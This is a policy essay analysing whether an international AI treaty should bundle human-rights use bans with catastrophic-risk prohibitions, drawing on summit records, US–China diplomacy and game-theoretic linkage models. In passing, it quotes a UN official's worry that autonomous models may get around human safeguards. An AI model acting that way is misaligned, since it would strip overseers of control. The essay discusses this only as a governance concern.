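If Lee is right, rights groups will support a bundle when they expect that they can get its surveillance articles enforced. EIA could rely on a public authority's records of individual shipments, but no international body keeps similar records of surveillance systems. The closest substitute is the UN human-rights system, including the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other's human-rights performance. It could publicise abuses but would lack the detailed evidence that EIA got from permits.

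Lee expects the theory to apply mainly to enforcement linkage, as in Peru's case, where the country risked losing its timber trade with the United States. The study therefore gives little reason to expect rights groups to support a bundled AI treaty if a government could use social scoring without losing the treaty's other benefits.

The politics also differ, because American environmentalists were asking their own government to restrain Peru, while a global surveillance ban would restrain American police too. The study measures only the positions that groups took, not whether their support got agreements ratified or made the public accept them.

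### Which prohibitions each campaign wants

Support also depends on what campaigners want from a treaty, which varies considerably. After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, five civil-society coalitions asked its co-chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Their joint read-out, published by Global Network Initiative, lists examples including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The coalitions present all of these restrictions as applications of existing human-rights law, and so give a catastrophic-risk prohibition the same legal basis as a surveillance ban.

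Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026), published three days before the Dialogue, gives a narrower list. It covers biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It leaves out weapons and loss of control.

The Global Call's ten examples include mass surveillance and social scoring. Its organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, but neither mass surveillance nor social scoring is among them. One of the workshops was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London in December 2025 that brought together 76 experts from 16 countries for a session on red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas from that session, and one of them, human rights and justice, includes political surveillance.

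| Subject | Five coalitions | Global Partners | Global Call's ten examples | London session | Global Call's six areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass or political surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
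| CBRN weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surveillance therefore stays on the list when organisers collect examples, but drops out when they look for what every workshop had in common. A subject can fail the second test even if most people support it. If each workshop independently had an 80% chance of raising a subject, the chance that all six would raise it would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real workshops are not independent, because the same organisers help to set the agenda, but any rule that requires a subject to come up at every workshop will remove some popular ones. AI control of critical infrastructure was also among the seven areas in London and is missing from the six, so the rule did not remove only rights.

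Political difficulty may also have played a part. According to The Future Society, participants in London thought that geopolitics limits the reach of red lines based on human rights, particularly when non-democratic states are involved. They also worried that national exemptions would weaken such rules. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. A surveillance ban is an obvious provision to drop under that approach, even though all of UNESCO's members have endorsed one in a non-binding text.

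Loss of control is similarly missing from the rights groups' lists. Human-rights law mainly covers what governments and companies do to people, so it applies less easily to a system that escapes everyone's control than to a police force using cameras. The coalitions call their list illustrative, however, so they have not rejected a prohibition on such systems. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), which summarizes a 180-person meeting in Geneva two days after the Dialogue opened, reports that participants in one session wanted developers to have obligations on controllability.

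Only manipulation, autonomous weapons and CBRN weapons are on both the coalitions' list and the Global Call's list of six areas. A campaign limited to these three could probably keep both movements allied for a while. But it would drop the surveillance ban that matters most to many rights groups and the loss-of-control rules that matter most to many safety researchers.

### Volker Türk's speech and letter

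Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has tried to bring human-rights and catastrophic-risk concerns together. In *HRC 63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) agreed with industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for agreed red lines, "cast iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification, and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He then turned to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and said human rights offered a way to navigate these issues.

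The speech gave AI safety a prominent advocate from outside the AI field. But Türk did not propose a surveillance ban as one of the red lines. He discussed digital surveillance later, as a tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He asked for red lines from countries that host AI and those involved in its supply chains, a much smaller group than the UN's membership. His proposal was therefore compatible with a narrow safety agreement among those countries, and he did not say that safety and surveillance belonged in one treaty.

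A week after the speech, he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or to stop autonomous models from getting around human safeguards.

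There is no clear sign that any company or government replied directly to Türk. Two days before his letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported him. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) describes this as part of a wider outcry over AI, so their support for a slowdown is not good evidence that Türk persuaded them.

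### Why rights groups might reject a bundle

Some rights groups fear that talk of existential risk distracts governments from people AI is already harming. Global Partners describes fabricated facts, deepfakes and manipulation as "not a distant risk but a present reality". Global Network Initiative reports that participants in one session at the Geneva meeting criticised safety research for concentrating on what frontier models can do and overlooking the conditions in which people use them. Participants in another session wanted policymakers to act on harms rights groups have already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus.

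Both concerns can nevertheless appear in one text. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) warns of mass surveillance as well as catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, known for warning about loss of control of AI, signed it alongside Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman, better known for work on AI's effects on society. However, the declaration does not mention loss of control and proposes no specific prohibition, so the signatories did not have to choose between priorities, as negotiators with limited time would.

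Protecting human rights and reducing catastrophic risk sometimes require the same work. Speakers in Geneva pointed out that a model's safeguards are easier to get around in languages with little training data. This exposes people who use those languages to harm, and it also helps anyone seeking a model's help with a weapon. Testing models in more languages would reduce both problems. A bundled agreement could require such tests, but so could a treaty on safety alone.

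Governments might also use rights language as cover for a security deal. A general clause on human rights could win campaigners' approval for a treaty that expanded monitoring of AI users and left police surveillance untouched. Many groups opposed the UN cybercrime convention for a similar reason, despite its safeguards. Participants in Geneva complained of "symbolic inclusion", in which organisers invite affected communities but do not explain how their contributions change the result.

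Campaigners can guard against this by withholding their approval until they have seen the final text. They could ask whether the surveillance article names particular practices, whether outsiders can report violations, and whether a violation has any consequence under the rest of the treaty. A clause that failed all three tests would mostly help governments present the agreement favourably. But groups that have spent years on a campaign will find it hard to disown the treaty it produced.

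Even a sincere attempt to include a surveillance ban could do harm if governments weakened it in public. A treaty that bans only "unlawful" mass surveillance could be worse than one that omits surveillance, which would leave existing human-rights law and the European Union's bans as they are. A government can pass a law that permits its own system and then cite the treaty in its defence. Removing a proposed ban during negotiations could also do harm, because judges may consult the negotiating record when a treaty's wording is ambiguous, and the removal is evidence that the negotiators did not mean to prohibit the practice.

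A clause stating that the treaty does not lower any existing protection would reduce these dangers. Even weak wording can help people who can cite it, as Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents did with the Helsinki Final Act. Rights groups therefore have good reason to accept a provision that adds a modest duty, such as publishing a register of police AI systems, but to prefer no provision to one that defines mass surveillance more narrowly than existing law does. They could continue their campaign without a treaty provision, and participants in London broadly thought that model laws, conditions on public purchasing and existing data-protection rules were a more practical route to red lines than an ambitious treaty.

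## Whether rights provisions drive away the United States and China

Rights groups can pursue a surveillance ban without the United States or China, but a prohibition on uncontrolled AI self-replication needs both countries to join. If rights provisions would keep either country out, including them in the same agreement could mean losing the catastrophic-risk provisions.

### Bayer's case for leaving human rights out

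Judit Bayer, a professor of media and international law in Budapest who specialises in AI and human rights, argued for a narrow first agreement in July 2025. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation that would oversee the development of very advanced AI, set basic safety requirements and respond to systems that misbehave. Its founding agreement would not refer to constitutional or human-rights values. Bayer presents this omission as necessary to get every major state to join.

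The argument has four premises: a catastrophe would threaten every state, states disagree about values, agreements that avoid values succeed more often, and an organisation with a narrow mandate can expand it later.

Most governments seem to accept that they share some AI dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security-policy centre, finds four worries in the policies of rival powers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The piece calls the last the most debated.

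Governments can share a concern without accepting the same obligations. GCSP reports growing agreement that developers should test advanced models before release, but President Trump's executive order of June 2026 makes such testing voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing. Mass manipulation also fits poorly on a list meant to avoid questions of values, because governments disagree about the boundary between persuasion and free speech.

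Bayer expected compromise to require little sacrifice because the danger was distant. That was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI had become a threat to global security. A strict limit today would restrict models that companies are already building, which gives governments more reason to want one but also means they would lose more by accepting it.

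States are divided by values, but also by interests unrelated to human rights. At the same Security Council meeting, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing wants loosened. Pakistan is a founding member of the 29-country AI organisation that China launched in July. A treaty that tracked or restricted chips would run into this dispute even if nobody mentioned surveillance.

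Bayer's own design also reintroduces values. She concedes that preventing a catastrophe presupposes that human life and civilisation are worth protecting, sometimes at the expense of profit. The organisation she proposes would control the software interfaces through which advanced models connect to other systems, and companies providing them would have to accept "basic ethical standards". Governments could veto those standards, and sooner or later one of them would ask whether the standards allow a company to supply a secret police force.

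### Standards bodies and arms control

Bayer's evidence that agreements do better without values comes from standards bodies, above all the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards. She does not compare how often different kinds of agreement succeed. She acknowledges that most of these bodies do not represent governments. Their members are largely engineers and companies that want their products to work together.

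Technical standards are easy to comply with. Suppose two companies each gain 2 if they use the same wireless standard and nothing if they use different ones. Once one has chosen, the other gains by matching it, and neither has a reason to cheat.

A ban on dangerous training creates the opposite incentive. Suppose two rival states each gain 2 if both stop and nothing if neither does, but a state that secretly continues gains 3 while its rival loses 1. Each then does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If its rival complies, a state has reason to comply only if the probability of getting caught, q, multiplied by the resulting loss, L, cancels the advantage of cheating:

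$$3-qL \le 2, \quad \text{or} \quad qL \ge 1$$

If inspectors caught half of all violations, the loss would have to be at least 2. Deleting a reference to human rights would not change the detection rate or the required loss.

Politics and values also affect standards bodies. In 2019 the IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because of American sanctions, and in 2021 it published a standard on handling ethical concerns in system design. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes increasingly contentious leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

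Bayer explains success better when she argues that international bodies are effective if they control something others need, as the International Monetary Fund controls loans and ICANN controls internet domain names. She also counts reputation as a useful incentive, citing the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation.

Cold War arms control would have been a better example for her argument than Wi-Fi. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in 1972 and abolished a class of them in 1987 in treaties that set no human-rights conditions.

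In January 1975 the United States enacted an enforceable condition, the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Within two weeks Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had signed with Washington in 1972. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Congress had also capped loans to Moscow, so the amendment may not have been the only cause. Yet in August 1975 the same Soviet government signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included non-binding text on human rights. This suggests that a great power may accept a statement about rights but refuse a condition with a penalty attached, which is a more limited claim than Bayer's.

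### Whether a narrow agreement would grow

GCSP supports Bayer's expectation of growth by citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where cooperation began with practical measures to reduce risk. States extended those arrangements because they wanted more of the same cooperation. Extending a safety treaty to limit government surveillance would be much harder, because some members want to keep that surveillance.

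Bayer compares the process to the development of the UN, but the UN's 1945 Charter already listed respect for human rights among the organisation's purposes. The European Union is a better precedent. It began with a coal and steel treaty in 1951, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding 58 years later, in 2009, even though its members were democracies that already belonged to the Council of Europe.

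The worked example shows why a reluctant power might never agree to an extension. Once the frontier power F2 has the catastrophic-risk prohibitions, the other parties can no longer offer them in exchange for the surveillance ban. They would need to offer a new benefit worth at least 5, whereas a payment of 2 would have been enough in the original package.

### What use bans would cost each power

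Neither government has published a list of the use bans it would refuse, but their laws and practices suggest they would object to different ones.

| Use ban | Likely cost to China | Likely cost to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass surveillance by governments | Very high | High for intelligence and immigration agencies, lower if the ban covered only live facial recognition |
| Social scoring | Depends on the definition | Low for the government, possibly high for companies that score people |
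| Manipulation, or passing an AI off as a human | Low | Moderate, because of free speech and company profits |
| AI-generated child abuse material | Low | Low |

For China, a surveillance ban would threaten the ruling party's means of control. Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* describes how the authorities in Xinjiang use facial-recognition cameras, compulsory phone software, DNA and voice databases and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs. Chinese data-protection law restricts companies but provides no meaningful independent oversight of the state's access to data. Probably no payment or safety rule would persuade Beijing to give up this surveillance.

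A ban on social scoring might restrict China less than the country's reputation suggests. China has no single national score; Risse describes a mixture of blacklists for particular violations, compliance systems for companies and local experiments. Beijing could sign a ban and argue that its blacklists only punish people for breaking the law. The EU's ban would leave some room for that argument, because it covers only scoring that leads to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

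The United States also has surveillance to protect. Its intelligence agencies intercept foreigners' communications on a very large scale, police and immigration officers use facial recognition, and the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law. But Americans can challenge these practices in court and vote against them. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. A different administration might therefore accept limits that the present one would refuse, although the Senate would still have to consent.

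The United States could have more trouble than China with a ban on manipulation. The US constitution strongly protects speech, and when the country ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to the article against war propaganda and incitement to hatred. Many American technology companies also make money by predicting and influencing what people do. China already restricts what chatbots may produce and requires labels on AI-generated content.

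The United States and China both export surveillance tools. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment study found at least 75 countries using AI surveillance, with Chinese companies supplying 63 countries and American companies 32. A ban that covered exports would affect both, though probably China more. Risse cites the study as finding Chinese systems in at least 75 countries, but that figure includes countries using AI surveillance from any supplier.

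Trump's current rejection of a "globalist scheme" covers international control of AI in general, not just these items, so removing the use bans would not satisfy him. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

### What Washington and Beijing have said and written

Human rights had almost disappeared from US–China summits by the time the two governments began to discuss AI. Human rights were on the agenda when President Obama received Xi in 2015, according to *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026). IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026) reports that official statements after Trump's talks in Beijing in May 2026 did not mention them. Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, Human Rights Watch's *Responding to Xi and Trump’s Illiberal World Order* (2026)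 predicted that the subject would almost certainly be missing again.

In preparing for the September summit, the United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. In public, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi said that AI's development must always remain under human control.

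After the summit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI items from both lists, which are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, which includes tariffs, drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas but not human rights. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

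Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The account doesn't mention human rights or any agreement on military AI. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

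The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" and that AI would not act alone in "major military actions". A small automated drone strike might breach the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. So far it rests on one official's spoken account, whereas both governments published the September commitments.

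Leaving human rights off the agenda has not been enough to produce a prohibition, since the United States and China have agreed in writing only to talk and to set up a channel for incidents. This doesn't show how either government would react to a rights provision, because there is no sign that anyone proposed one. Amodei, of Anthropic, had suggested to the Security Council a different order, starting with a simple ban, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by verification and only then a global alert system.

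Rivalry over technology probably explains more of the slow progress. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Still, even the September commitments might have failed if Washington had insisted on discussing Xinjiang.

### A superintelligence agreement governed by two powers

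Even a narrow agreement without use bans could require the United States and China to give up a great deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and put all large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

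The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that, according to GCSP, South Korean and Chinese frameworks use to identify advanced systems. It would have prohibited both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly four times as many operations as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly five times as many. Governments that agree on which dangers matter could still disagree widely about what to forbid.

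In Scher and colleagues' plan, which does not involve rights provisions, the United States and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because the agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. They want broad membership in the agreement itself because they expect that, without wider enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up with the two powers within a couple of years. Other states would join because of American and Chinese influence, for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions.

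Scher and colleagues also point out that a halt would reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and deliberate misuse, so even governments that do not fear a loss of control could support it. A provision that serves several purposes can widen a coalition without linkage, because no government has to accept a second provision it dislikes.

The proposal treats surveillance and police-state oppression as serious dangers that humanity could probably survive. It acknowledges that the agreement itself would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though less risk than the present course. For example, intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips, and inspectors would interview researchers. The proposal also accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

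### The declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

The three declarations below, from international AI summits, provide some evidence of which texts the frontier powers will sign. All are non-binding, and none contains a prohibition.

| Summit | Main subject of the declaration | Signatories | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
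| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, skills and voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a short text that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also said that the protection of human rights needed attention.

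The Paris statement supported AI that is "human rights based". China signed it and the United States did not, the opposite of what one would expect if the phrase itself had been the problem. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that AI had to remain free from ideological bias. Britain also refused to sign, but its government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

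A year later, the same American administration signed the New Delhi declaration, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration could do both because the declaration required nothing of it.

The change of president in January 2025 is the simplest explanation for the American refusal in Paris. Under President Biden, the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights. The summits had also changed. Chesterman recounts that the organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the name of the Paris meeting, and that many participants compared it to a trade show. The Paris statement covered the environment and jobs as well as rights, and any of these subjects could have deterred the United States from signing.

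A frontier power may also decline to sign a text about safety. China took part in the ministers' session at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign its statement, which supported common thresholds for severe AI risks. The summit declarations are too few and differ in too many ways to give good reason to think that general language on human rights drives either power away.

### China and the UNESCO Recommendation

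UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI goes further than the summit declarations by naming particular practices. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China adopted it, but the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. The United States rejoined in 2023 but had not adopted the Recommendation by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It has since given notice that it will leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026.

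China's support for the UNESCO Recommendation, like that of other members, is weak evidence that it would accept a binding ban. China kept its blacklists and its surveillance in Xinjiang after adopting the Recommendation.

But adopting the text may have carried some political risk. Governments often fight over non-binding texts because critics can quote them later, and China could have objected to this sentence. China accepted a specific limit at UNESCO, at least on paper, whereas several governments in the cybercrime negotiations accepted a general statement on rights but resisted specific limits.

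China's response to the same sentence in a binding draft would be more informative. China might accept a ban that applied to companies, because its own rules have restricted private use of facial recognition since June 2025. If it did but asked for a police exemption, the Recommendation would look like empty talk on government surveillance and a more sincere commitment on private surveillance.

The UNESCO and Bletchley texts count against one part of Bayer's proposal. If China can sign documents that refer to human rights and even reject mass surveillance, negotiators do not have to remove every such reference to keep it in the talks. The prospect of enforcement is much more likely to make it leave.

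### Whether a narrow deal would entrench abuses

Even if a narrow agreement is the only kind both powers would sign, it could make the abuses it leaves out harder to end. Risse argues that when a state has strong AI and strong regulatory powers but little commitment to rights, regulation can multiply repression. A treaty might give such a state new authority to monitor computing and question researchers, and might keep the most capable systems in facilities the state supervises. Governments that needed China's cooperation on AI might also stop criticising it over Xinjiang, and Washington's partners might stop criticising American surveillance.

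Defenders of a narrow deal can reply that leaving a practice out of a treaty does not authorise it. Uyghurs would gain nothing from a surveillance ban that China refused to sign, and a global catastrophe would kill them too. Governments can also cooperate on one danger without staying silent about everything else. President Reagan pressed the Soviet government about dissidents and emigration while negotiating the 1987 missile treaty.

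Chesterman gives a different reason to keep the first agreement narrow. He thinks global governance lacks red lines on uncontrollable AI, while governments can deal with problems such as bias under existing human-rights and product-liability law. This argument is better than Bayer's because it does not depend on the claim that values spoil agreements. However, it is least convincing for surveillance by the United States and China. China signed the main UN treaty on political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States maintains that the treaty does not apply to what it does abroad.

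The strength of the reply depends on what the deal achieves. A deal that reliably stopped the training of systems that could escape control could be worth signing with a government that commits serious abuses. But a deal that only creates a dialogue and an incident channel would prevent too little to justify silence about those abuses. Any treaty should at least include privacy limits on its own inspections, which the United States and China could accept without reducing their existing surveillance.

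## How tightly the two sets of provisions should be tied

Governments can tie human-rights and catastrophic-risk provisions together more or less tightly, which gives them options between a full bundle and a narrow safety treaty like the one Bayer proposes. The strictest method is a tie-in, a rule that no state may join one half of the agreement without the other. *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2002) distinguishes this rule from linkage in general, which lets states trade concessions across issues without forbidding them to make an agreement on one issue alone.

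### Degrees of bundling

The table applies six arrangements, ordered from tightest to loosest, to the earlier four-party example. F1 and F2 are frontier powers, R is the rights-minded bloc, and D is the developing bloc. C is the set of catastrophic-risk prohibitions and U is the set of use bans, both at full strength and with no payments.

| Arrangement | Who accepts C | Who accepts U |
| --- | --- | --- |
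| One text, accepted whole | F1, R, D | F1, R, D |
| Shared text, opt-out from U only | All four | R, D |
| Shared text, opt-out from either half | F1, F2, R | R, D |
| Separate texts negotiated together | F1, F2, R | R, D |
| C now, with a promise to negotiate U | F1, F2, R | Nobody yet |
| C with a reference to rights in the preamble | F1, F2, R | Nobody |

A single text that states must accept in full gives supporters of U the most leverage, because F2 cannot have C without U. No other arrangement gives F2 a reason to accept any limit on surveillance. But F2 would walk out with its full strength intact, and F1 might follow, so R has to compensate F2 or weaken the ban to keep them in. This arrangement therefore creates the most pressure to dilute it. Negotiators writing a single text are also the most likely to use one set of exemptions for both halves, which would weaken C too.

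If states may opt out of U but not C, both frontier powers will opt out of U and keep everything they gain from C. D has to accept C to get U, and still comes out ahead by 1. All four then accept C in full, and nobody needs to dilute U, because governments that dislike it can opt out. But U then binds no frontier power. D would also gain more from a separate treaty on U, so this arrangement lasts only as long as R refuses to sign one.

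If states could opt out of either half, D would drop C. The treaty would still have four signatures, but its commitments would be the same as under two separate treaties. Opt-outs, like the differing commitments that Gilligan defended, suit use bans better than catastrophic-risk prohibitions.

Separate texts negotiated together allow some trading. Conconi (2001) notes in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* that in the 1980s Canada and the United States negotiated changes to patent rules and energy supply alongside their free-trade agreement but not as part of it. R could similarly hold up the text of C until the text of U was ready, but it would lose this leverage once the frontier powers had signed C. Separate texts also keep a broad security exemption in one from affecting the other.

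A promise to negotiate U later requires almost nothing of the frontier powers, so it doesn't drive them away or weaken C, but it also gives R and D very little. A framework convention that leaves the details to later protocols is a more serious version of the promise. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think it may be the most workable form for an AI treaty, but warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on the issues where states already agree. Such a treaty might prohibit AI help with biological weapons immediately and leave surveillance to a protocol. R and D would gain a permanent forum for their demands, but F2 could still refuse to join the protocol.

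A reference to human rights in the preamble leaves D outside and gives nobody leverage. The agreement is also unlikely to lose any members over it, since both frontier powers have signed texts that mention human rights.

### When a compulsory tie-in backfires

One argument for a tie-in is that it would hold an agreement together, since a state that left one half would lose the other. Conconi and Perroni tested this idea in a model of three identical countries that trade with each other and share the same pollution. They asked whether an agreement among all three on both trade and pollution would survive if any country could propose an alternative and the others could respond.

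In one of their cases, imports matter a lot and a tie-in saves the agreement. Each country gets 0.722 from full cooperation. Without a tie-in, one country could leave the pollution agreement, keep its trade benefits and get 0.742, and the other two would do best to accept this. With a tie-in, it would also have to leave the trade agreement and get only 0.642, so it stays.

In another case, imports matter little and the tie-in destroys the agreement. Full cooperation is worth 0.907 to each country. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, provided the other two continue to cut pollution. Whether they continue depends on the rule:

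| Response of the two remaining countries | Each of them gets | The country that left gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both agreements | 0.866 | 0.923 |
| Keep trade, stop cutting pollution | 0.868 | 0.859 |
| Drop both agreements | 0.863 | 0.863 |

Without a tie-in between the trade and pollution agreements, the two remaining countries would keep only the trade agreement if the third left, so the third would not gain by leaving. With a tie-in, those two must keep both agreements or drop both. They are better off keeping both, so the third country can leave and still benefit from their pollution cuts.

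Conconi and Perroni also tried 190 combinations of two of the model's settings. The tie-in made a difference in 37% of them, stabilising the full agreement in nine-tenths of those cases and breaking it up in the rest. These figures describe one model and are not the odds for a real treaty. Some of the results changed when they assumed a different way of bargaining.

The harmful case could arise with AI. If a frontier power left a bundled treaty, its rivals might want to suspend their own training limits but keep the surveillance ban. Suspending the limits would be dangerous, but the prospect of it might keep the frontier power in the treaty. If the rivals could suspend the limits only by abandoning the surveillance ban too, they might keep both, and the state that left would benefit from their restraint.

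Tying the provisions together helps only if a state that leaves would lose a benefit it values. A surveillance ban is not such a benefit for F2, but access to advanced chips might be. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins are more promising for small environmental problems than for large ones such as climate change, where states gain more by staying outside. Preventing an AI catastrophe resembles the large problems, so a tie-in would need to offer a very valuable benefit.

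### Whether governments would choose to link

Governments also have to agree to link the issues. Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, study a game in which governments vote on linkage before deciding whether to join any agreement. One issue is a public good, such as lower emissions, which also benefits states that don't join. The other is a club good, such as shared research, whose benefits go mostly to members. Linking the two can bring more states into the public-good agreement, because they want the research. But the linked agreement never has more members than the research agreement would have had alone, and it may have fewer.

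Suppose, with made-up figures, that three of ten states would join a separate safety treaty and all ten would join a separate shared computing centre, but only six would join if the two were linked. Without the link, a state outside the safety treaty gets a benefit of 4 from the restraint of the treaty's three members. As one of six members of the linked agreement, it would get a net benefit of 5 from the safety provisions, but its benefit from the computing centre would fall from 4 to 2 because fewer states would contribute. Its total benefit would fall from 8 to 7, so it would vote against the link, even though the link would double the safety treaty's membership.

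Carraro and Marchiori assume that the governments are identical, that the vote on linking must be unanimous, and that each government is so cautious that it supports the link only if its worst result with the link is better than its best result without it. A majority vote would make linking easier, as would benefits that outsiders could not share. More complicated negotiations would make it harder.

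In the four-party example, the governments differ, and the link fails for a simpler reason. Both frontier powers prefer C alone, while R and D prefer the full package. The link would fail under a unanimity rule, and a simple majority vote would tie. Even if R and D won such a vote, the frontier powers could leave and sign C with each other. Supporters of a bundle therefore need to show more than that it would produce a better result overall.

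### Pooling the power to enforce

A link can affect whether states comply as well as whether they join. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) models two governments that deal with each other repeatedly on several issues. Both gain from cooperating on every issue, but each is tempted to cheat. In a linked agreement, cheating on one issue ends cooperation on all of them. An issue has spare enforcement power if a government would lose more from the end of cooperation on that issue than it would gain by cheating on it.

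Suppose that a frontier power would gain 2 from cheating on C and lose 5 in cooperation, and that it would gain 4 from cheating on U and lose only 2. Under separate agreements, it complies with C and cheats on U. If the two are linked, cheating on either ends both agreements, so a government that cheats at all might as well cheat on both. It would then gain 6 and lose 7, so it complies with both. Linkage works here because the net loss of 3 from cheating on C exceeds the net gain of 2 from cheating on U.

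But if cheating on U is worth 6, the frontier power gains 8 by cheating on both and still loses only 7. It then cheats on C as well, although it would have complied with C under a separate agreement. Spagnolo acknowledges that a badly designed link can reduce cooperation. For a government that relies on surveillance to stay in power, cheating on U is probably worth closer to 6 than to 4.

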